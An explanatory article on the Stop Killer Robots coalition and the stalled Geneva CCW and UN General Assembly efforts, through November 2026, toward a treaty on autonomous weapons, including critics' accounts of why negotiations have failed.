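# The Stop Killer Robots campaign and the stalled treaty on autonomous weapons

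## The campaign and the Geneva talks, 2013 to 2022

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. It went public in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Since 2014, governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate agreements. As of December 2026, those discussions have not led to treaty negotiations.

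A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person picks its target and decides to fire. A person activates an autonomous weapon, but its sensors and software then determine what it strikes and when. The coalition's name suggests humanoid machines. At the campaign's launch, the roboticist Noel Sharkey tried to correct that impression by describing "computer-directed weapons systems" that find and attack targets once launched.

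### The coalition and its first demand

According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), representatives of seven NGOs set up the coalition at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. By the London launch on 23 April 2013, its steering committee had nine member organisations. The five international members were Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (a group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists that Sharkey co-founded), the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The four national members were Article 36 in Britain, the Association for Aid and Relief in Japan, Mines Action Canada, and IKV Pax Christi in the Netherlands. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch became the first coordinator. Several of these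 groups had already campaigned for the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

Article 36 called for a ban in March 2012, shortly before the coalition was formed. Its *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013) describes the organisation as the first NGO to do so. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case against the weapons. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) interpreted the directive as effectively the world's first moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, although it could lapse after ten years and senior officials could waive it.

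In 2013 the coalition wanted a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, imposed before armies fielded them. It sought the ban through an international treaty, along with national laws. The founders argued that a machine lacks the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh whether an attack is proportionate, both of which international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires. They also argued that it would be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer was responsible for an unlawful killing. They feared an arms race, and expected governments to go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk.

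Over the following years the coalition came to frame its aim around *meaningful human control*, its standard for how far people must direct and be able to limit a use of force. The phrase has no agreed legal definition. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) outlines what it requires: users should be able to understand and predict a system's behaviour, and there should be limits on the kinds of target it may engage and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. By this standard, someone who sends a weapon to search a whole district for a day does not control the attack merely by launching it, because they cannot foresee what it will hit.

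The demand also came to distinguish between types of weapon. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) proposes a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, as well as those that target people, and would regulate all the rest. Diplomats call this a two-tier or two-track approach. It allows some autonomous weapons under conditions, and many governments had come to support some version of it by 2022.

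### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW is a framework. States adopted it on 10 October 1980 and it entered into force in December 1983. The main treaty contains general provisions, and the actual prohibitions sit in protocols, each a binding agreement on one kind of weapon or hazard. Under Article 4 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may leave the others alone. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists five, with these numbers of parties in July 2023:

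| Protocol | Adopted | Content | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Prohibits weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect | 119 |
| II | 1980, amended May 1996 | Restricts mines, booby traps and similar devices | 106 (amended version) |
| III | 1980 | Prohibits attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons | 115 |
| IV | 1995 | Prohibits lasers designed to blind permanently | 109 |
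| V | November 2003 | Sets duties to deal with unexploded and abandoned munitions | 97 |

In November 2026, press reports claimed that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays the claim from the Guardian. It is defensible if it means limits on using a weapon, the last of which was the mines amendment of May 1996, but wrong if it means any binding law. A group of experts negotiated Protocol V in 2002 and 2003, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *CCW Protocol V on Explosive Remnants of War* describes obligations in it, including responsibility for explosive remnants in territory a party controls. The CCW has passed no new law in the more than twenty years since then. Austria's delegate complained in a United Nations summary record that five years of work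 on a further mines protocol had ended without agreement in 2006.

A new protocol usually starts with a working group. The member states meet once a year, or about every five years in a larger Review Conference, and decide what a Group of Governmental Experts should do next, which is called the group's mandate. According to the United Nations, a mandate may be to negotiate a new protocol or only to study a problem, so much of the diplomacy in Geneva is about the mandate's wording. A group with a mandate to "discuss" can talk for years without anyone being obliged to propose treaty text. The group reports back, and the states then accept the report and set the next mandate. If they adopt a protocol, it enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it.

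States take all these decisions by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion quoted by Human Rights Watch defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". One objection is therefore enough to stop a proposal, whether it concerns a treaty text, a mandate, a report or the agenda for the week. The word "consensus" does not appear in the convention. Under Article 8, a majority of at least eighteen parties can have a conference called on a new protocol, and the conference may "agree" on one. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refer decisions back to Article 8. The veto comes from how states have long interpreted and applied these provisions.

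A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state that opposes one could avoid new obligations by letting the text pass and declining to join. If it vetoes the text instead, it prevents the other states from making the rule in the CCW.

### From the first meeting to the 2021 Review Conference

The CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013, the year the campaign launched, when its member states asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reproduces the mandate, which was "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the Fifth Review Conference in 2016, states replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all member states, which began work in 2017.

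The group's main product in its first years was a list of eleven guiding principles, which it adopted over 2018 and 2019. They reaffirm that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons but create no new obligations. The campaign had said in advance that it would not accept such a text as an answer. In a March 2019 statement for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham told delegates that many of the 90 states at that week's meeting wanted to move to treaty negotiations. She dismissed guiding principles, declarations, codes of conduct and compendiums of best practice, and said she suspected that military powers were using the talks "to placate civil society". She said the campaign's faith in the forum was "rapidly dissipating", and that the campaign would keep coming to Geneva but put more work into national capitals and the UN General Assembly.

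The pandemic then disrupted the talks. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the first meeting planned for that year, due to open on 10 August, had been postponed. In November 2020 the member states failed to agree on a programme of work for 2021, and the talks stalled again.

The Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, was the first since 2016, which made it the natural occasion to seek a stronger mandate. The expert group met in the weeks before it but could not agree on any recommendations. At the conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, which speaks for more than 100 states, said a legally binding treaty or protocol was urgently needed. Austria, New Zealand, South Africa and the Holy See asked for negotiations. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, which found little support, and Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing law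 applies.

States adopted a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", with ten days of meetings in 2022. The mandate did not mention negotiating. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, reported that the US representative called it "a dream mandate" for everyone, since it ruled nothing out. Sharkey called it "a complete failure, a disaster really". On the last day, Switzerland and fifteen other states recorded their dismay and warned against abuse of the consensus practice.

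Accounts differ slightly on which countries blocked progress. Three days after the conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible. Its 2022 report names Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as examples. Kahn lists all five. Russia and the United States appear in every account, and none attributes the opposition to a single country, although the events of 2022 made it look that way.

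Meanwhile, reports of autonomous weapons in war had begun to appear. Kahn cites a 2021 UN report on Libya's civil war, in which investigators thought that the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made quadcopter, had probably tracked and targeted fleeing fighters in one engagement. If they were right, a ban could no longer be entirely pre-emptive.

### The meetings of 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February. At the expert group's March session, its delegation refused to adopt the agenda, arguing that sanctions kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The dispute took up two of the session's five days, and the states spent the other three in informal, closed meetings with no procedural standing.

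At the 25 to 29 July session, the group's chair, Brazilian ambassador Damico, circulated a draft report with conclusions on both prohibitions and regulations. Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022) describes what followed. For four days almost every delegation worked on the draft, while Russia objected to any prohibition or regulation in it. On the final day Damico consulted privately with some states, including Russia, and returned with a new draft at 17:15, less than an hour before the formal close. It omitted the sections on prohibitions and regulations, as well as previously agreed language on risks. Russia refused to reopen any of the text, even to correct grammatical errors, and the meeting accepted it at 22:00.

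NGOs were nearly excluded from this. Earlier in the week, Russia and India had tried to stop them from commenting on the draft report and interrupted one speaker, but the chair let the speaker continue. On the last evening, when the meeting moved to a room without interpreters or a live stream, Russia demanded that civil society leave. Mexico, Pakistan, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and many other delegations objected, and Damico refused the demand.

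At the annual meeting of member states in November, the formal session ended at 18:00 on Friday the 18th. Delegates again changed rooms, and Russia again insisted that the NGOs leave. Several states defended the NGOs as before, but this time the chair, a Polish ambassador, gave way and asked them to go, according to Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022). Some hours later the remaining delegates settled the one substantial question still open, the number of meeting days for 2023. Most states had wanted twenty, but they agreed on ten, the number Russia preferred.

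Acheson (2022), in *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 11*, gives much the same account, and adds that Russia objected even to other delegations' use of the word "blocking", because it does not occur in the rules of procedure. Both accounts come from the campaign's side, Acheson's from a project of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which is a reason to discount their indignation somewhat. On the exclusion of NGOs, the campaign maintained in July that Russia was misquoting the rules. The draft rules of 2006 support the NGOs less than that suggests, because they allow NGOs into public meetings but generally keep working groups private. If the 2022 rules had the same provisions, the NGOs' place in informal sessions depended largely on custom, though the custom was old and most of the states that spoke wanted to keep it.

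### The campaign's position at the end of 2022

After nearly ten years, the campaign had not secured a treaty or a mandate to negotiate one. But governments were meeting every year to discuss autonomous weapons, which had not been on the CCW's agenda before 2013. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the campaign. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was due to report on the same weapons in May 2013, a month after the campaign's launch, and would probably have drawn some diplomatic attention to them even without the campaign.

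Sixty people from 33 NGOs attended the campaign's planning conference on the eve of its launch. The coalition had more than 160 member organisations by August 2020 and more than 185, in 67 countries, by December 2021. Outside the coalition, more than 4,500 artificial intelligence experts had signed open letters calling for a treaty by 2019. The best known of these letters dates from 2015.

Declared support among states also rose, though the counts are not directly comparable. Human Rights Watch listed 30 countries in August 2020 as calling for a ban, and 40 in December 2021 as calling for new law to "ban and restrict" the weapons, a looser test. In October 2022, 70 states joined a statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly. Some of this support was qualified. China is on both Human Rights Watch lists, but only for a ban on use, and campaigners told Kahn that it defined the weapons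 so narrowly that much of what it was building would not count. Pakistan backed a treaty but said it needed such weapons against India unless the treaty covered every country.

The campaign relied on polls by the market research company Ipsos to gauge public opinion. Ipsos asked the same question three times. In January 2017, 56 percent of respondents across 23 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports 61 percent opposed and 22 percent in support among 18,795 adults polled in late 2018. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports 61 percent opposed and 21 percent in support among 20,505 adults in 28 countries, polled from November 2020 to January 2021. Human Rights Watch (2021) published this last result as 62 percent opposed, from a slightly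 smaller sample. The rise from 56 to 61 percent may be partly due to the change in which countries were polled.

These were online panels, and in ten of the 28 countries, including Russia, China and India, they overrepresented richer, better educated or more urban people. The question was about using the weapons and did not mention a treaty. A separate poll in ten European countries included a question about a treaty, and Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that almost three in four respondents wanted their governments to work for a prohibition.

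In the 2018 poll, which included states that opposed negotiations, opponents of the weapons outnumbered supporters by 59 to 18 percent in Russia, 54 to 21 in Great Britain and 52 to 24 in the United States. Israelis split evenly, at 41 percent each. Supporters led only in India, by 50 percent to 37, and their share there had risen to 56 percent by the third poll.

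## Why the talks produced no treaty: the campaign's account and its critics

Stop Killer Robots blames the lack of a treaty on a few heavily armed states and the consensus rule that lets them block the rest. After the Review Conference of December 2021, the campaign argued in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails as a handful of states* that a minority including the United States and Russia was investing heavily in autonomous weapons and using the rule to "hold the majority of states hostage". It counted 68 states in favour of a legal instrument. The campaign has kept to this explanation, adding in *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the veto often works by leading delegates to weaken strong wording until nobody objects to it.

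Events in 2026 fit this account well. The expert group finished three years of work early on 5 September with a report that Human Rights Watch called "significantly watered down" in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relayed the findings of a Washington Post investigation into the final day for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In a closed meeting, American and Russian diplomats removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users take ethics into account, and that before a strike a person review the targets an AI system has identified. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. At the Review Conference in November, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority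 at first backed negotiating a protocol by 2028, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate".

The veto explains how the objectors blocked a treaty in the CCW. But the CCW also worked by consensus when it banned blinding lasers in 1995 and adopted Protocol V in 2003. A veto only matters if some state wants to use it, and the campaign says little about why these states do, beyond that they are investing in the weapons. The consensus rule also doesn't prevent willing states from negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. By August 2026, 130 countries had expressed support for a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), and the veto cannot explain why they had not started negotiating without the others.

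### The objecting states' reasons

The United States and Russia have both argued that existing law covers these weapons. In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the US delegation called the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons in armed conflict. In a 2021 paper, Russia said that humanitarian law applies fully to highly autonomous weapons and "does not need to be modernized or adapted" for them. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, Russia still held in October 2025 that the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, together with each state's own legal review of new weapons, were enough.

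Their other argument is that autonomy could make war less harmful. The United States developed this argument in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018) and listed possible uses in a statement on *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020). These included munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better awareness of civilians on the battlefield, better estimates of an attack's effects, less need to fire immediately in self-defence, and automating the selection and engagement of targets "to improve speed, precision, and accuracy". The Russian Foreign Ministry has also argued that suitable systems can outperform human operators and make fewer errors.

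The two-tier treaty the campaign now wants would still allow most of what is on that American list, including self-deactivating munitions and sensors that warn of civilians, so those examples are not arguments against it. The dispute is about weapons that select and engage targets automatically, and the treaty would prohibit only some of these. The precision argument does have force for the prohibited weapons, because a machine that hit fewer civilians than a soldier would be harder to oppose on grounds of civilian harm. But the argument is a prediction, and it would need evidence from actual use.

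The claim that existing law suffices is harder to take at face value. WILPF, the women's peace league in the coalition, reported in 2026 that some delegations opposed wording on human control because it does not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether a safeguard meets present needs, whatever its history. The two sides therefore disagree about substance, since those who say the law suffices also oppose adding the duty of human control that the campaign wants.

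As 谭 noted, several of the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The United States had therefore accepted similar safeguards as policy, which it can revise on its own, while opposing them in an international text. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published the new version by late September. Perhaps the United States objected to being bound by the safeguards, or perhaps it was about to loosen its policy as well.

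Russia has been more open about military interests. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it referred to states' "legitimate defense interests", insisted on decisions by consensus, and called moving the issue to another forum counterproductive. It also pointed out that the weapons have no agreed definition, though Russia's own veto makes it harder to agree on one.

Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute puts part of the blame on how both sides frame the choice. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, he argues that public debate treats a binding treaty as the only possible success, although many policymakers also see value in political declarations or in guidance on existing law. He suggests that states may agree on more than they realise, but allows that a franker debate could also reveal deeper divisions. The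 November conference was a fair test of this idea, and the result was discouraging. By Løvold's account, the majority stopped insisting on a binding result during the last night, but Russia still refused to "negotiate" the weaker instrument.

### A campaign modelled on earlier ones

The German political scientists Rosert and Sauer (2020) argued in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the campaign's own strategy was part of the problem. They compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the coalition, so the criticism came partly from inside.

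They looked at how campaigners described the problem, how they won over the public and governments, and which institution they used. In outline, the comparison looks like this:

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Autonomous weapons, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | One familiar and dreaded injury | Maimed civilians, with photographs and hospital data | A function many weapons can have, with no typical injury |
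| Actors | Sweden, France and the Red Cross, with little public campaigning | More than a thousand NGOs, with Canada in the lead | 160 NGOs and 30 states, with no leading state |
| Institution | CCW | CCW, then separate talks with a two-thirds vote | CCW |
| Outcome | Protocol IV, October 1995 | Treaty, December 1997 | None |

The laser ban is the precedent campaigners like best, because states agreed on it before armies had fielded the weapons widely. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to prepare for the ban, and preferred persuading governments to shaming them. The United States at first opposed a ban, then led the support for it and got the text it wanted. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, but the protocol covers only weapons designed to blind permanently, and armies kept their laser range-finders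 and target designators.

Landmines were a harder case at first, since armies considered them lawful, defensive and indispensable. Campaigners changed that view with data from field hospitals, pictures of people who had lost limbs, and studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars.

On the public and government side, Rosert and Sauer had little to criticise. Their objection is that the campaign reused arguments that suited mines. A mine is an object that one can recognise and collect. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, that an operator may switch on for one task and off for another, and that an observer often cannot see from outside. It leaves no characteristic wound. The name "killer robots" attracts the press, but it also makes the problem sound futuristic, which helps opponents call the talks premature. (Rosert and Sauer point out that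 at least one weapon in service, the Harpy loitering munition, already selects and engages targets without human intervention.)

The legal argument against mines does not transfer well to autonomous weapons either. Campaigners had called mines indiscriminate because a mine cannot tell who steps on it. The campaign argued that autonomous weapons could not tell civilians from combatants, but better sensors and software might change that. Even opponents of the weapons accept that some uses could be lawful. Because the campaign's argument depends on the limits of current technology, the United States can counter it more easily than the others by arguing that autonomy can make weapons more precise.

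Rosert and Sauer made three proposals:

- **Argue from human dignity.** A machine that decides to kill a person treats that person as an object, however accurate it is. Technical progress does not weaken this objection, and they expected the public to feel it more strongly.
- **Demand a duty of human control.** A ban requires a definition of the banned weapon, which is where the talks kept getting stuck. A rule that people must keep control over the use of force applies to any weapon, whatever anyone calls it.
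- **Contest the consensus rule inside the CCW.** Since the veto rests on practice, supporters could press for majority voting. Rosert and Sauer thought it too early to leave, because only 30 member states backed a ban and no influential government was leading them.

Their diagnosis of the arguments is persuasive, but their comparison cannot establish whether better arguments would have produced a treaty. They acknowledge that they cannot rank the factors, and because both earlier campaigns succeeded, they have no failed campaign to show what failure usually looks like. Their evidence also allows a simpler explanation. The laser ban passed once the United States supported it, and the landmine treaty was negotiated without China, India and Russia. The main military powers have not supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, and other states have not negotiated one without them.

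### When to leave Geneva

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, drew nearly the opposite lesson about institutions. Her World Politics Review column, *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’ Has Just Been Cleared*, is undated but appears to be from January 2022, shortly after the Sixth Review Conference. She argued that campaigners go to the CCW to meet diplomats, test their arguments and recruit friendly governments, with little hope of persuading the states that hold a veto. When the talks fail, the failure discredits those states and gives the others a reason to leave. On this view the 2021 conference was useful, and she was surprised that the campaign had not reached the same point after the 2016 conference.

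Her comparison is based on dates. The CCW's review of its mines rules ended in May 1996 with restrictions but no ban. Canada launched separate talks that year, and states signed the landmine treaty in December 1997. Campaigners against cluster munitions also made one attempt at a CCW Review Conference, in 2006, then moved to talks led by Norway and had a convention in 2008. Autonomous weapons had been before the CCW since 2014 and had gone through two Review Conferences by the time she wrote, and a third has since taken place.

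The year 2016 does not really belong in a series with 1996 and 2006. The conferences in those two years left campaigners with little more to expect from the CCW, whereas in 2016 states upgraded informal meetings to a formal expert group, which gave campaigners a reason to stay for at least a few years. The landmine campaign also had a longer history than a single failed attempt suggests. In *Regulating new tools of warfare*, the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares examined six arms treaties and found that weaker agreements had preceded every one of them. For landmines, this was the CCW's original protocol of 1980, seventeen years before the ban.

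The cases differ more clearly in leadership. Rosert and Sauer thought 30 supporters were too few to justify leaving the talks, yet by their own account only 25 states had backed Sweden's declaration on cluster munitions when Norway decided to go ahead. Those 25 included several European middle powers, and Norway was willing to host the process. Carpenter agreed that a treaty on autonomous weapons needed a state with the commitment and money to do the same, and named New Zealand, Austria and Germany as possibilities. No government has yet opened separate treaty negotiations.

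She also predicted that governments would next meet about such a treaty somewhere other than Geneva. They met in Geneva in March 2022 and have continued to meet there. In May 2025, 96 states attended the UN's first meeting in New York devoted to autonomous weapons, but Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* describes it as informal consultations. If failure in the CCW does push states towards other forums, it has done so far more slowly than she expected.

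A treaty without the major powers might also not hold well. Carpenter cites evidence that the landmine treaty changed the behaviour of states that never joined, as do Rosert and Sauer. But in 2025 several European members, having come to see mines as useful again, announced or pursued withdrawal, as the lawyer Natalie Nunn points out in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation of AWS* (2026).

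### Weapons that armies want

Of the explanations for the stalemate, the campaign and its academic critics discuss military usefulness least. It is central to *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, published in winter 2025 by Project Ploughshares, a coalition member since 2015. The article attributes the stalemate to missing "political will", which alone adds little to the fact that governments did not act. Its more informative claim is that few states will prohibit what they increasingly regard as the future of warfare.

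The article's leading example is the Ukrainian attack of 1 June 2025, in which 117 drones struck Russian bomber bases. People chose the targets, so the drones were not strictly autonomous weapons, but once locked on, a drone could complete its attack even if jamming cut its link to the operator. An army that faces jamming every day has an obvious reason to want this capability, and more of it. The article also suggests that while Russia used its veto enthusiastically, other military powers "quietly welcomed the cover". If so, the number of states that openly objected in 2022 understates how many were content with the result.

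Nunn reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the CCW's protocols. In her reading, rules worked when states adopted them early and tied them to a precise feature, as with undetectable fragments and blinding lasers. Armies had already built mines into their planning when the CCW tried to restrict them, and the consensus rule acted as a "regulatory ceiling" on what it could achieve. The incendiary weapons protocol covers only munitions "primarily designed" to burn, and governments have argued ever since about those that burn as a side effect. Nunn would therefore base the rules for autonomous weapons on what a system may do, and prohibit systems from selecting and attacking people without meaningful human control. She treats blinding lasers as a model, while Rosert and Sauer stress how they differ from autonomous weapons, but all three prefer rules about functions to rules about categories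 of weapon.

If Nunn is right about timing, a treaty was most achievable before armies depended on autonomy, but in those years opponents could dismiss the subject as speculative. The ICRC had partly avoided this problem in its work against blinding lasers, because everyone already knew what blindness was. Armies were using autonomous weapons by the time there was comparable evidence about them.

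### From a ban to two tiers

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots can fairly reply that its demands changed. Its mission in the *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) was still "to ban fully autonomous weapons", and at the end of 2019 it was still demanding a "new ban treaty". Rosert and Sauer had already noticed a duty of human control in the campaign's 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty. By December 2021 Stop Killer Robots was publicly endorsing a combination of prohibitions and positive obligations. Its public demand therefore changed mainly between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. Its mission in the *Annual Report 2023* (2024) was to prohibit systems that target people or operate without meaningful human control. A new mission statement, in the report for 2025, refers to "human dignity" and to a treaty that would "prohibit and regulate".

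The campaign eventually came to support a majority procedure too. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots advised states that they could use the majority route in Article 8 of the convention if the November conference could not agree on a mandate. Any state could propose a negotiating conference in writing, and 65 members would have to agree to it. By the campaign's count, 66 members had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, one more than required. However, it is easier for a state to say it is ready than to call a conference over American and Russian objections. Article 8 also does not specify how the conference would make decisions.

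The campaign has thus adopted something close to each of Rosert and Sauer's proposals, whether or not it took them from the article. It has published little about how it judges its own choices. Its *Inflection point at the CCW* reviews nine years of expert meetings and makes recommendations to governments, but is about the talks rather than the campaign. It comes closest to a strategic reassessment in the 2025 annual report, where executive director Nicole van Rooijen explains the decision to also work on AI targeting and decision-support systems, partly to build pressure for the treaty.

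The softer demand may have helped with governments in the middle. In 2020 Austria was the only EU member among the 30 states calling for a ban. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to move towards negotiations on the expert group's text. Fourteen of them, including France and Germany, were EU members. Readiness to negotiate is a weaker commitment than support for a ban. The war in Ukraine and the existence of a draft may also have mattered more than anything the campaign did.

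The opponents have made no comparable shift. Russia, the United States, India, Israel and the United Kingdom were all missing from that group, which had grown to 46 by November 2025. The appeal to dignity has had no visible effect on Russia, which denied in a 2025 submission that principles of humanity or "the dictates of public conscience" could be sufficient grounds for prohibiting a weapon. In September 2026 the United States helped remove the requirement for human review of targets, five years after the campaign had stopped asking for a complete ban.

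## The General Assembly resolutions and the November 2026 conference

Human Rights Watch concluded in 2022 that supporters of a treaty should stop trying to win over the objecting states and should instead negotiate outside the CCW. It blamed the consensus rule first, but also pointed to three other weaknesses. The member states disagreed about whether they wanted new rules, they had set no deadline, and NGOs had no guarantee that they could stay in meetings. Human Rights Watch recommended a process with NGOs present, a fixed deadline and decisions by vote, in which every participant had already accepted the goal.

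Its report compares two ways of doing this. In the first, a government invites like-minded states to talks outside the UN, as Canada did for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. The host can limit full participation to states that have endorsed a declaration in favour of a treaty, which keeps out those that only want to slow the work.

Alternatively, the UN General Assembly can convene the talks, as it did for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In 2015, 138 countries voted for a working group on nuclear disarmament, and in 2016, 123 voted for a conference to negotiate a ban. The conference met for a week in March 2017 and for three weeks in June and July, and adopted the treaty with one vote against and one abstention. Any UN member could attend. NGOs had less access than in the independent talks because the conference kept them and the Red Cross out of the closed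 meetings on the final text.

Human Rights Watch would have accepted either route. All of its examples produced treaties, so they are weak evidence of how often such attempts fail. The nuclear talks went quickly partly because the nuclear-armed states stayed away, and none has joined the treaty since.

### Four years of resolutions

The General Assembly has 193 members, about 65 more than the CCW, and it decides by majority, so no single state can veto a resolution. It can ask the Secretary-General for a report, arrange consultations or call a negotiating conference, but it cannot oblige a state to give up a weapon, because its resolutions on disarmament are recommendations and a treaty negotiated at an Assembly conference binds only the states that join it. Drafts go first to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every member also has a vote.

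The First Committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The votes below are listed as for, against and abstaining.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 (1 November) | 152–4–11 (22 December) | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 (5 November) | 166–3–15 (2 December) | Consultations in New York |
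| 2025 | 156–5–8 (6 November) | 164–6–7 (1 December) | Completion of the CCW experts' text |
| 2026 | 163 in favour (29 October) | No vote reported by 5 December | |

In 2023, the resolution received 164 votes in favour in committee (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) but 152 in the full Assembly, mostly because fewer countries voted. The voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) lists 26 countries that did not vote. CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against.

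In this resolution, states asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect views on autonomous weapons and on the role of people in the use of force. He was to consult governments, international organisations, the Red Cross, NGOs, scientists and industry. His report followed in 2024.

Austria put forward the 2024 text with 27 co-sponsors. The full Assembly's vote on it, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), was the highest so far. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) reports that only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and that China, India, Iran, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine were among the fifteen that abstained. The resolution led to the New York consultations of May 2025, which Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* describes as the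 first such talks to include all states. The consultations were informal, so governments could not adopt a treaty text or start negotiations there.

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) called on the members of the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument that the expert group was drafting, "with a view to future negotiations", but did not provide for another round of consultations in New York. This was more cautious than requesting a conference or even further consultations, and it may have reassured some governments. Abstentions fell from fifteen to seven, and India, Ukraine, Romania and the three Baltic states no longer abstained.

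The number of opponents doubled to six, though. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists them as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had neither opposed nor abstained on the 2024 resolution. Russia had told Guterres that moving the issue out of the CCW would be counterproductive, but it voted against a resolution that left the issue there, so its objection cannot have been only to the forum.

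The 2026 First Committee vote took place less than three weeks before the Review Conference. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) treated its 163 votes as evidence of broad political support for international controls.

### Why the talks returned to Geneva

The Assembly could have convened a negotiating conference, but none of these resolutions did so. Each received more votes than the 123 that launched the nuclear talks. But voting for a report or a consultation commits a government to very little, and some governments would probably have hesitated to vote for negotiations over American and Russian objections.

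The expert group in Geneva also had a draft, a "rolling text" in which its chair had gathered the group's work and which he revised as discussions went on. In the 2025 resolution, states called the text "a significant milestone" and noted Guterres's remark that the CCW's work was moving in the right direction. Guterres was not defending delay, since he wanted states to negotiate a binding instrument on the two-tier model. The group was due to report in 2026 and a Review Conference was due the same year, so supporters had a practical reason to see the process through before starting again elsewhere.

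The group adopted its report on 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) says that 128 countries agreed on the text, which defines the weapons, in talks overseen by the Netherlands. It describes the text as a first step towards negotiations on a possible treaty. If the countries did agree on a definition, that weakened one of Russia's arguments, that nobody had agreed what an autonomous weapon was. The United States and Russia had removed several safeguards from the draft, but Human Rights Watch still judged the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

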